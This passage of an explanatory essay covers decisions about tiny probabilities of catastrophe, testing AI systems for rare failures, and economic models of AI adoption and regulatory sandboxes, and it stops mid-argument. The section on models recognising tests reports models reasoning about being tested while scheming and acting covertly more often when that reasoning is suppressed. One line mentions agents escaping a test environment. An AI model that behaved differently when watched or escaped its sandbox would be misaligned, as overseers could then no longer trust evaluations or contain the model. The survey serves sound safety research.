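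In "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values", Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show how hard it is to avoid this result. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. That seems a good trade, and so does each one after it, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of an unimaginably long life, and dies that night.

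The argument has two premises. One is that a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slight fall in the probability of winning it. The other is transitivity: if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Together they imply that, however small the chance of winning, some prize is big enough to make that chance better than a sure year of life. The same reasoning applies to losses, with bigger disasters in place of bigger prizes.

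Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Someone who rejects the first must say that at some point a tiny fall in probability matters more than any increase in the prize. For losses, this means that some disasters are so bad that a much worse one hardly counts as worse. Capping the loss has this effect, so adopting Pindyck's limit on marginal utility also means rejecting the first premise. Someone who rejects transitivity could think every trade an improvement and still prefer the ticket she started with. Beckstead and Thomas find both of these positions, and the conclusion itself, hard to accept.

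Hayden Wilkinson accepts this conclusion in "In Defense of Fanaticism" (2022). He uses "fanaticism" for the view that any sure benefit, however large, is worse than some tiny chance of a much larger one. One of his arguments does not depend on a long series of trades. Suppose that the total value of the world includes the lives of people in the ancient Indus Valley, and that nobody knows how good those lives were. If this uncertainty is wide enough, adding it to both the sure benefit and the gamble can give the gamble a better chance of exceeding any given total. Almost everyone agrees that an option with this property is better.

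Someone who rejects fanaticism would therefore have to take the gamble while she is ignorant about the Indus Valley. Yet she knows she would prefer the sure benefit whatever an archaeologist told her. It seems absurd for her choice to depend on facts about ancient lives that she cannot affect.

Bradley Monton argues in "How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility" (2019) that it is rational to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. If a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet, maximizing expected value may require you to hand it over, because you can't be certain that he is lying. Monton thinks this is a mistake. He reasons that a person has only one life and that a tiny chance will almost certainly make no difference to it, so an average over countless repetitions is a poor guide. The threshold may differ from person to person, and Monton puts his own at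 about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

Monton's argument is more convincing for a gambler than for a government, which makes many decisions on behalf of many people. Weitzman objects to a similar practice in economics, where analysts set small and uncertain probabilities to exactly zero. He thinks this is arbitrary and may discard the most important part of the problem.

### A thousand small steps

Ignoring risks below a threshold probability works especially badly for staged decisions. Suppose a decision maker ignores every risk below 1 in 1,000, and a project has a thousand steps, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of disaster. She accepts every step, which exposes her to about a 39 percent chance of disaster over the whole project (1 − 0.9995^1,000).

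Suppose that each completed step gains 0.2, and that each step has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a disaster that loses 1,000 and ends the project. The expected loss from each step's risk is 0.5, which is more than the gain, so by expected value even the first step should be rejected. Taking all thousand steps has an expected value of about −236. If a rule ignores risks below a threshold, a developer who knows the threshold could get any dangerous project approved by dividing it into small enough steps. A monthly ceiling on the risk from developing AI has the same weakness unless the total risk is also limited.

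Petra Kosonen's "Probability Discounting and Money Pumps" shows that people who ignore small probabilities can end up paying for nothing. Suppose a decision maker uses the same threshold of 1 in 1,000. She would refuse a contract that pays 1 but has a 1 in 600 chance of causing a huge loss. But if the contract takes effect only when a coin lands heads, the chance of the loss is 1 in 1,200, so she ignores it and pays a small sum for the contract. If the coin lands heads, the chance rises to 1 in 600, and she pays again to cancel. If it lands tails, she has paid for nothing. Kosonen concludes that this kind of exploitation undermines the case for ignoring small probabilities.

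A defender of the threshold can reply that people should judge whole plans instead of single steps. The thousand-step project has a 39 percent chance of disaster, far above the threshold, so the decision maker should reject it at the start. Similarly, someone who decides before the coin toss what she will do after heads, and sticks to that plan, never pays twice.

This reply works when one person or organization controls the whole plan and knows how long it is. It helps much less if a thousand companies take one step each, because each company's whole plan then carries a risk of only 1 in 2,000. The defender must also say where a plan ends. If a plan covers everything a society will ever do, the total risk of disaster is unlikely to be negligible, and the threshold no longer excludes anything. Expected value avoids this problem because it counts every small risk, whoever takes it and however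 they divide the project.

### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Anyone who uses a very small probability must also ask where the number came from. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in "Probing the Improbable" (2010), point out that a calculated risk is the risk if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

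P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A published analysis usually gives only P(X | A). When this figure is tiny, the second half of the formula can be far larger.

Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. Before it opened, some people feared that its collisions might create black holes or an exotic form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, and that the Earth and the stars are still here. Ord and colleagues praise the thoroughness of the safety work but point out that even a careful argument can fail because the theory is wrong, the model leaves something out, or someone has made a mistake in the calculation.

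Suppose an argument implies that the chance of disaster is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed. If the chance of disaster would be 1 in 1,000 given a flaw, the overall probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. An error that overstates the risk hardly matters, since the true risk can be lower by at most one in a billion.

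Physicists and engineers do make such errors. The designers of the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954 assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute little to the explosion. It contributed a great deal, and the bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

In the running example, suppose L is 1,000,000 and researchers calculate that the technology has only a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. Deploying then seems to be worth about 9. Now suppose there is a 1 percent chance that their argument is flawed, in which case the chance of danger is still the original 2 percent. The overall chance of danger is then about 1 in 5,000, and deploying is worth about −191. Deploying would be worthwhile only if the chance of a flaw were below about 1 in 2,200.

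P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, is the hardest number to estimate. A flawed argument does not make disaster likely, and someone could use the formula to block any project by choosing a high enough figure. The figure should reflect how dangerous people would think the project was if they had never seen the argument. It may be very low for a collider that repeats what nature already does, but there is much less reason to assume so for a technology with no natural counterpart.

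The same reasoning limits how often anyone could use Monton's threshold. An analyst who reports a risk below 1 in 2 quadrillion would need to be almost that certain that the analysis had no relevant mistakes, and few analyses of a new technology could justify that much confidence.

Adding a second, independent argument helps more than making the first more precise. If two independent arguments both put the danger at one in a million, and each has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. The full probability falls to about 3 in a million, and deploying is worth about 7. As with repeated tests, the second argument adds much less if one mistake could invalidate both.

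## How much can be learned about a rare catastrophe before it happens?

Waiting before an irreversible choice is worth only as much as what people learn in the meantime. The calculations so far have assumed tests with known error rates, but nobody knows the error rate of a test for a disaster that has never happened. Often the main evidence is that nothing has gone wrong yet, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many chances there were for something to go wrong.

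### The rule of three

Suppose a system has an unknown probability p of failing each time someone uses it, and that n independent trials produce no failures. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean run, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million takes 3 million such trials.

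"With 95 percent confidence" means that if the true rate were above 3/n, a run this long without a catastrophe would happen less than 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95 percent chance the true rate is below 3/n. That probability also depends on what people had reason to believe beforehand.

The number of trials needed to show that a technology is safe enough to deploy rises in proportion to the possible loss. If the technology brings a benefit of 10 when all goes well, deploying it is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below about 10 ÷ L, where L is the loss. Demonstrating this takes about 300 trials without a disaster at L = 1,000 and 300,000 at L = 1,000,000. Each trial would also have to carry the same risk as a real deployment, which is unacceptable if the failure is a catastrophe.

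### A clean record in the running example

The rule of three assumes nothing about the failure rate in advance. In the running example, people start with more information: the technology is dangerous with probability 0.02 and otherwise safe. Suppose a safe technology never fails, while a dangerous one fails visibly, but harmlessly, once in 1,000 trials. A dangerous technology then has about a 37 percent chance (0.999^1,000) of getting through 1,000 trials without a failure. By Bayes's rule, the probability of danger after 1,000 clean trials is

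(0.02 × 0.368) ÷ (0.02 × 0.368 + 0.98) ≈ 0.0074.

A thousand clean trials therefore lower the probability of danger only from 2 percent to about 0.74 percent. At L = 1,000, this is just low enough to justify deployment, which requires a probability below about 0.99 percent.

The result depends heavily on how often dangerous technologies fail in trials. The last column of the table shows the result if nine in ten dangerous technologies fail once in 1,000 trials and the rest never fail in trials.

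| Clean trials | Dangerous ones fail once in 1,000 | Dangerous ones fail once in 100,000 | One in ten dangerous ones never fails in trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 100 | 1.81% | 2.00% | 1.83% |
| 1,000 | 0.74% | 1.98% | 0.87% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1.94% | 0.29% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001% | 1.81% | 0.20% |

If every dangerous technology fails on average once in 1,000 trials, a moderate number of clean trials can justify deployment even when the stakes are very high, about 7,600 at L = 1,000,000. But if one in ten dangerous technologies never fails in trials, clean trials cannot lower the probability of danger below about 0.2 percent. Deployment at L = 10,000 requires a probability below 0.1 percent, so no number of clean trials would justify it.

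Some dangers may appear only at full scale, for example because they arise when millions of copies of a system interact. A dangerous technology then passes small trials as often as a safe one, so the probability of danger stays at 2 percent however many trials it passes. Delaying deployment to run these trials therefore teaches nothing about such a danger.

### Near misses and smaller disasters

A near miss is an event that would have become a disaster if one more thing had gone wrong. Suppose a system has run 1,000 times with no disasters but ten near misses, in which only the last safeguard worked. The disaster rate is the near-miss rate, about 1 percent, multiplied by the chance that the last safeguard fails.

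Ten successes out of ten are weak evidence that the safeguard is reliable. A safeguard that fails 26 percent of the time would still have a 5 percent chance of working all ten times. Since 1 percent of runs needed the safeguard, the disaster rate could be as high as 0.26 percent, only slightly below the 0.3 percent limit that the rule of three gives for 1,000 runs.

Engineers can learn much more from near misses if they can test the last safeguard on its own. If it works in all of 300 separate tests, its failure rate is probably below 1 percent, and the estimated upper limit on the disaster rate falls to about 1 in 10,000. This assumes the safeguard works as well in an emergency as in a test, but the fault that causes a near miss may also weaken the safeguard.

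An incident can also change the estimated probability that a technology is dangerous at all. If dangerous technologies have incidents ten times as often as safe ones, a single incident raises a 2 percent probability of danger to about 17 percent. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a test environment is evidence of this kind. Its weight depends on how much more often such escapes happen with dangerous systems than with safe ones.

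Smaller disasters can help analysts estimate the chance of larger ones if both have the same causes and follow the same pattern. Even then, the estimate may be badly wrong, because a record of moderate events could fit either a thin-tailed distribution or a fat-tailed one.

### Do survivors' records understate the risk?

People can find evidence of a past disaster only if humans survived it or evolved after it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that historical records therefore understate the risk of disasters severe enough to wipe out humanity.

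In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Given that humanity is still here, the probability that the eruption happened is

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 1/11.

The true chance is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as the event becomes deadlier. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history is no basis for confidence about events that would certainly have killed everyone. They apply this to the argument that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have not destroyed the Earth. If cosmic rays had done so, nobody would be here to notice.

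Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* uses the ages of planets to estimate how often planet-destroying events occur. If such events were common, observers should expect to live on a planet that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. By this method, the rate of the most extreme physics disaster, a collapse of empty space, is below one in a billion per year.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is evidence of a low risk, and that this cancels the bias. Suppose people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 50 percent or 1 in 11.

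1. Among histories with survivors, finding exactly one eruption is about 4 times as likely if the chance is 50 percent. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues point out.
2. Surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 11.
3. Together, these facts favour the lower chance by about 72 to 1. If eruptions were harmless, one eruption in 11 periods would favour it by exactly the same ratio.

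So people can use the observed frequency without adjusting it. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies the same record but was never in danger. She could have discovered that humanity had died out, but she has the same evidence about eruptions as people on Earth and should reach the same estimate.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* uses a game of Russian roulette to argue that survivors can learn from having survived, even though nobody can observe their own non-existence. You pick one of two guns at random, knowing that one fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger, survive, and have to play again. If surviving were no evidence about which gun you have, you would have no reason to keep it rather than switch. But a player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has about a 1 in 1,000 chance.

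The reply seems right, but survivorship bias is still a problem when analysts choose whom to study. In Thomas's example, a man looks for ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has died of a heart attack. This is weak evidence about the diet, because he chose people who had not died of anything. If he had picked ten young people on the diet and found them all alive at 100, that would be good evidence. Similarly, an analyst who judges a technology only by the companies still using it may miss the ones it ruined.

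Long survival can provide strong evidence about old dangers. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall estimate the natural extinction risk from the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. By the rule of three, that record limits the risk to about 1 in 67,000 per year. The same record offers no similar reassurance about a new technology. If a technology has existed for ten years without causing a disaster, its annual risk could still be as high as 26 percent.

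### Testing AI systems for rare failures

AI developers can run many more trials than volcanologists can, but their systems also have many more chances to fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) reports that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models answer billions a day. By the rule of three, 1,000 answers without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3 percent, which would mean 3 million failures in a billion queries.

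Asking each question only once misses many failures, because a model can give a different answer each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests. When the model answered each request 10,000 times, at least one answer was harmful for 74 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

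Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, and correct for the change by weighting each answer. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as a thousandth of an answer. This method, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas ruling out a rate that high by the rule of three would take 30,000 samples with no harmful answers. It works only if the altered model can produce every kind of harmful answer that the original can.

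Jones and colleagues forecast failures by extrapolation. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer. This probability, p, may be tiny but is rarely zero. They convert p into a score, −log(−log p), and find that the highest score in a set of queries rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to a much larger number of queries.

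Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict how risky the worst of 90,000 queries would be, 86 percent were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72 percent of forecasts were that close, and 34 percent were too low. The method assumes that the test queries are typical of those in real use, and it bases each forecast on only ten scores, which is little data.

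Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for rare events in stages. They generate random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme responses, search for more prompts whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeat. If each of four rounds keeps the most extreme tenth, the final group has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The method needs as few as 200 responses and no access to the model's internal workings. But Eshra and colleagues used it to measure wasteful behaviour, such as endless repetition, and they warn that its probabilities do not estimate how often a behaviour will occur in real use.

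OpenAI's researchers have tried to make the test queries more realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next response. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method was right 92 percent of the time about whether a type of error would become more or less common.

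*OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports on a study of about 1.3 million conversations. The study's estimates of how often a behaviour would occur were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and some by a factor of about ten. Even if none of 1.3 million conversations contained a failure, the true rate could still be about one in 430,000, or some 2,300 failures in a billion queries. Conversations with an earlier model may also give a more capable model no chance to use its new abilities.

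### When a model can tell that it is being tested

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) examined whether 12 models could tell tests from real use. The models were shown records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked which were tests. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the company's newest model scored higher than its other models in the study.

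A model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted, or may not change its behaviour. Li and colleagues measure neither tendency, but they cite evidence that models sometimes do consider it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs in which it schemed. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during its training.

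Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that a model's reasoning about being tested affects its behaviour. As *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes the experiment, models behaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed this reasoning, and less often when researchers added it.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements about being tested have little effect on the models' behavior. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one model because the model seemed to recognize the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on tests can mislead unless they specify which kind of evaluation awareness was measured.

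The running example shows how much evidence is lost. Suppose a dangerous model has probability r of recognizing the 90/10 test and behaving like a safe one. Since safe models also raise an alarm 10 percent of the time, the test now misses a share 0.1 + 0.8r of dangerous models. If the result is immediate and L = 1,000, the test is worth

6.82 − 16r.

If r is 20 percent, the test's value falls by almost half, to 3.62. Above about 43 percent, the test is worth nothing because even a clean result would not justify deployment. If r is 100 percent, a clean result leaves the probability of danger at 2 percent. Repeating the test doesn't help if the model recognizes it every time.

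An alarm raised by a simulated test may also be weaker evidence of danger than it appears. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it has noticed that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can gather some evidence about a rare catastrophe without counting past incidents. Astronomers, for example, can estimate the risk from asteroids by searching for them with telescopes instead of counting old craters. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent is to examine its internal workings for signs of danger.

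So far, this work has established more about whether models recognize tests than about whether they are safe. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical classifier could use a model's internal activity to distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with scores above 0.7 on the scale that Li and colleagues use. This shows that the models' internal activity differs between the two kinds of prompt, but not that the difference affects their behaviour.

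An experiment by Hua and colleagues, described in *A Calibrated Instrument*, comes closer to showing such an effect. They trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This adjustment restored some of the evidence lost when the model recognized the test. But the researchers had created the difference themselves, so they knew what to look for.

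Suppose an inspection could find the flaw in half of all dangerous models and never raised a false alarm. Finding nothing would lower the probability of danger from 2 percent to about 1 percent. If dangerous models failed once in 1,000 trials, it would take about 700 trials without a failure to lower the probability as much. An inspection might also reveal a danger that appears only at full scale, provided its cause is already present in the model. None of these studies shows how often an inspection would find a catastrophic flaw. Researchers can measure how often they find flaws they planted, but a flaw that arises in training may be harder to find.

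## Is it better to learn about a risky technology by waiting or by limited use?

Economists have modeled how fast society should adopt AI while nobody knows how dangerous it is. In some models it is best to hold back for decades, and in others it is best to move quickly. Most of the disagreement comes from whether the economists assume that people learn about the danger by waiting or only by using the technology. The most recent model allows for both.

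### If knowledge comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which starts with an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. There may be a disaster, meaning that the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses. If there is one, it comes at a random time. Every sector using the technology then suffers damage each year, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

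A sector should switch when its gain this year is greater than what it risks this year:

extra output > p × λ × η × (loss from being stuck).

Here p is the current probability that a disaster will ever occur, λ is its yearly hazard rate if so, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back to the old technology. A sector that cannot switch back loses the old technology's output from then on and also incurs any damage in excess of the new technology's output.

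Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. If p₀ is the starting probability, Bayes's rule gives

p(t) = p₀e^(−λt) ÷ (p₀e^(−λt) + 1 − p₀).

Acemoglu and Lensman start p at 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser harms too. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, so λ is 5 percent. Half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The discount rate is 4 percent, and the old technology improves by 2 percent a year. The new one starts out equally good and improves by either 2.6 or 3.8 percent a year.

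With these numbers, and as long as no disaster happens, the formulas give a best path that reaches full adoption in about 40 years if the new technology improves slowly and almost 60 if it improves fast.

| Year | Probability that a disaster is coming | Sectors using it, 2.6% growth | Sectors using it, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
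| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The slow pace of adoption depends heavily on how slowly people learn. If a coming disaster took 5 years on average to occur instead of 20, each quiet year would be much stronger evidence of safety, and adoption would be complete after about 21 or 25 years.

### Why faster progress can mean slower adoption

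The faster-improving technology gets its first users around year 9 instead of year 18, but after about year 22 it should be less widespread than the slower one. This is the model's most surprising result, and the reason for it can be seen in a single sector.

Suppose the damage in a sector would be twice the new technology's output. If growth is slow, switching in year 30 gains 0.20, measured in units of the old technology's output that year. Getting stuck would mean 50 in lost output from the old technology and 86 in net damage. The chance of getting stuck that year is about 0.13 percent, so the expected loss is 0.18. This is less than the gain, so the sector should switch.

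With fast growth, the gain is 0.72, more than three times as large. But the damage grows with the technology's abilities, and when it grows at 3.8 percent a year, discounting at 4 percent barely reduces it. The net damage comes to 858 and the expected loss is 1.20, which exceeds the gain, so the sector should wait. Waiting a year forgoes one year's gain, while a mistake does more damage every year from then on. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption falls towards zero.

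Acemoglu and Lensman qualified this result between their working paper, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), and the published version. In the working paper's summary, the only condition was that damage be proportional to the gains in productivity. In the published summary, the damage must also be large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth justifies more adoption. They also changed their description of the best path from "convex", meaning that adoption speeds up over time, to "typically convex", and added that their conclusions depend on the modelling assumptions and "should be interpreted with caution".

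The assumption that damage is proportional to the technology's capability matters just as much. In one version of the model in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024), the damage stays the same size however capable the technology becomes. Faster growth then leads to faster adoption, and adoption is much quicker at both growth rates than it is with proportional damage. Acemoglu and Lensman think proportional damage better fits most of the feared harms of AI, since a more capable system does more harm when misused. That seems right for cyberattacks and disinformation, though perhaps not for a harm such as human extinction, which cannot get any larger.

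The model's weakest point is its account of learning. Nobody uses the technology for the first 9 or 18 years, yet people become steadily more confident that it is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by saying that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. But if the danger appears only in use, years without use provide no evidence about it. The probability of disaster would then stay at 20 percent, and under the same condition for switching, the first sectors would switch only around year 37 or 12, when the new technology had become good enough to justify the full original risk.

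### If knowledge comes only from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. In the model, society chooses how widely to use AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the probability that people find out before the second period equals the share of possible uses allowed in the first. They therefore learn nothing if they allow no uses and learn the truth if they allow all of them.

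Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. Benefits and damage in the second period count for 90 percent as much as in the first. Without learning, society should adopt AI if the probability of harm, p, is below 25 percent, the point where the benefit equals the expected damage.

If society can withdraw AI after finding harm, full use in the first period is worth

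(1 − 4p) + 0.9 × (1 − p) = 1.9 − 4.9p.

The second term is the benefit of continuing when AI proves safe. The total is positive as long as p is below about 39 percent. At 30 percent, for example, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but gain 0.63 in the second from having learned whether AI is safe. Partial use is never best here, so society should adopt AI everywhere or not at all, depending on p.

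Now suppose that nobody can withdraw AI where it is already in use. If the first period reveals no harm, society extends AI to everyone. The plan is then worth

(x + 0.9)(1 − 4p) + 2.7p × x(1 − x).

The first part is what the same plan would be worth if nobody learned anything. The second is the value of the information, which is zero if x is 0, because unused AI reveals no harm, and zero if x is 1, because nobody is left to protect. The information is worth most when half of the possible users have AI and the other half are waiting.

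The best share is 1/2 + (1 − 4p) ÷ (5.4p), up to a maximum of 1. Society should adopt fully if p is below about 15 percent and partly if p is between 15 and about 29 percent. When p rises above that range, the best share drops from 41 percent to zero, because even the best partial adoption is then worth less than never starting.

Some formulas in the January 2024 draft do not follow from its own value calculations. They would put the 39 percent cutoff at 61 percent and the 29 percent cutoff at 33 percent. But if p is 30 percent and adoption is irreversible, the best partial adoption is worth −0.07, so society should adopt nothing. These errors change the numbers but not the direction of Gans's conclusions. The same conclusions appear in the summary of the published article, *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025).

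Gans also compares learning by doing with what he calls lab learning, where people discover the harm without using AI widely. The last column of the table shows the best first-period share if a laboratory always finds the truth within one period.

| Probability of harm | Nobody learns | People learn by use, reversible | People learn by use, irreversible | Laboratory finds the truth, irreversible |
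|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 28% | 0% | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If adoption is irreversible, learning by doing makes optimists more careful and some pessimists bolder. The prospect of a laboratory result can only favour delay. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language account of the research, says that real-world learning removes the reason to delay, but this is true only when adoption is reversible. In Gans's own model, almost a third of the possible uses are held back when the chance of irreversible harm is 20 percent.

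Gans's argument for speed also weakens as the stakes rise, and his model gives little reason to rush into a catastrophic tail risk. If the possible damage is 1,000 instead of 4 and society cannot learn by use, it should accept a probability of harm of up to 0.1 percent. Learning by use raises this limit to about 0.19 percent if AI is reversible, but to only 0.12 percent if it is not. Gans says that the harms he has in mind, such as job losses, misinformation and cyber threats, have precedents in recent history.

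### How large must a trial be?

Small trials do badly in the irreversible version of Gans's model. If the probability of harm is 28 percent, giving AI to 42 percent of users is worth about 0.03, but giving it to 10 percent loses about 0.02. Finding no harm in the smaller trial lowers the probability only to 26 percent, which is still too high to justify wider use. The smaller trial therefore cannot change the decision, like the weak tests that were worth nothing to a decision maker who would refuse anyway.

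This happens because Gans assumes that a trial covering 10 percent of users has a 10 percent chance of finding the harm. Real trials may do much better. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) let the chance of learning rise quickly at first and then level off. In one version of their formula, the chance is the square root of the share of people who take part, so a trial on 1 percent of the population has a 10 percent chance of producing information and a trial on 25 percent has a 50 percent chance. In the extreme version, even the smallest trial would be enough to produce information.

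A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to one user in a hundred is easy to catch with a few thousand users. For a system that causes trouble only when most of a country's banks rely on it, Gans's proportional assumption may be roughly right or too optimistic. Gans similarly says that laboratories can identify the direct effects of AI but not those that appear once everyone has adjusted to it. For example, a new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change people's behaviour after release.

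In the newspaper article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends more small experiments instead of a pause in AI development, so that people find harms while they can still limit the damage. His model supports this advice only if small experiments reveal more than the model assumes.

### Regulatory sandboxes

Companies left to themselves would adopt faster than is optimal in any of these models, because they bear only part of the harm. Suppose that companies in Acemoglu and Lensman's example count damage as its square root, so that damage of 5 counts as about 2.2. Full adoption would then come after about 31 or 40 years, instead of 43 or 59.

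A tax on using the technology can slow adoption, but a single rate for all sectors cannot change the order in which they adopt it. This matters when the companies that would harm others most would suffer least themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy and profitable for social media platforms. Under a uniform tax, those platforms would still be among the first to adopt the technology.

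Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox". Sectors that could do little damage may use the technology freely, while the rest must wait until a set date, when people will know more. In their model, they prove that some sandbox is always better than no regulation, as long as companies ignore part of the harm. Combining it with a tax is better still. The regulator needs to know roughly how much harm each sector could do. Acemoglu and Lensman consider this reasonable because the EU's AI Act already sorts uses by risk.

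The term "regulatory sandbox" usually refers to a trial that lets a firm offer a new product to a limited number of customers under supervision. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced one in 2015, and Guerreiro and colleagues report that more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach. American and German transport authorities also test self-driving vehicles in controlled settings.

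Guerreiro and colleagues explain why a regulator might want a trial of this kind instead of a tax. Developers and regulators disagree about the danger, and a regulator cannot know what a developer really believes. A developer who is sure its system is harmless expects to pay almost nothing under a tax on harm, so the tax barely affects its decision. Guerreiro and colleagues favour a two-stage rule. The regulator first either allows immediate release or requires a test on a limited group. After a test, it either allows wider release or orders withdrawal. This works because the decision no longer depends on the developer's beliefs.

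Their model assumes that short-run harm equals long-run harm plus random error that averages to zero. A test can therefore mislead in a single case, but not systematically. That assumption leaves out the most worrying kind of danger, one that always looks harmless at first.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In practice, regulators can learn both by waiting and by doing. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning, and the two can interact. For example, a side effect might appear only after people have used a technology widely for several years. In the model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up the technology and can never scale it back down. The regulator does not know what the firm has learned or how much it cares about harm to other people.

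Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may have scaled the technology by each date. To set the cap, the regulator asks how she would scale the technology if she controlled it and had only her own evidence. In a simple case, she might allow 1 percent of possible users in the first year and everyone in the second if no harm has appeared. The firm pays no tax below the cap and may scale more slowly, but it may not exceed the cap.

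The advantage of this rule is its worst case. Any rule works better with some firms than with others. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that no rule does better than the speed limit in the case that is worst for it, and that even then society can expect to do as well as if the regulator had run the technology herself. Their argument has two parts:

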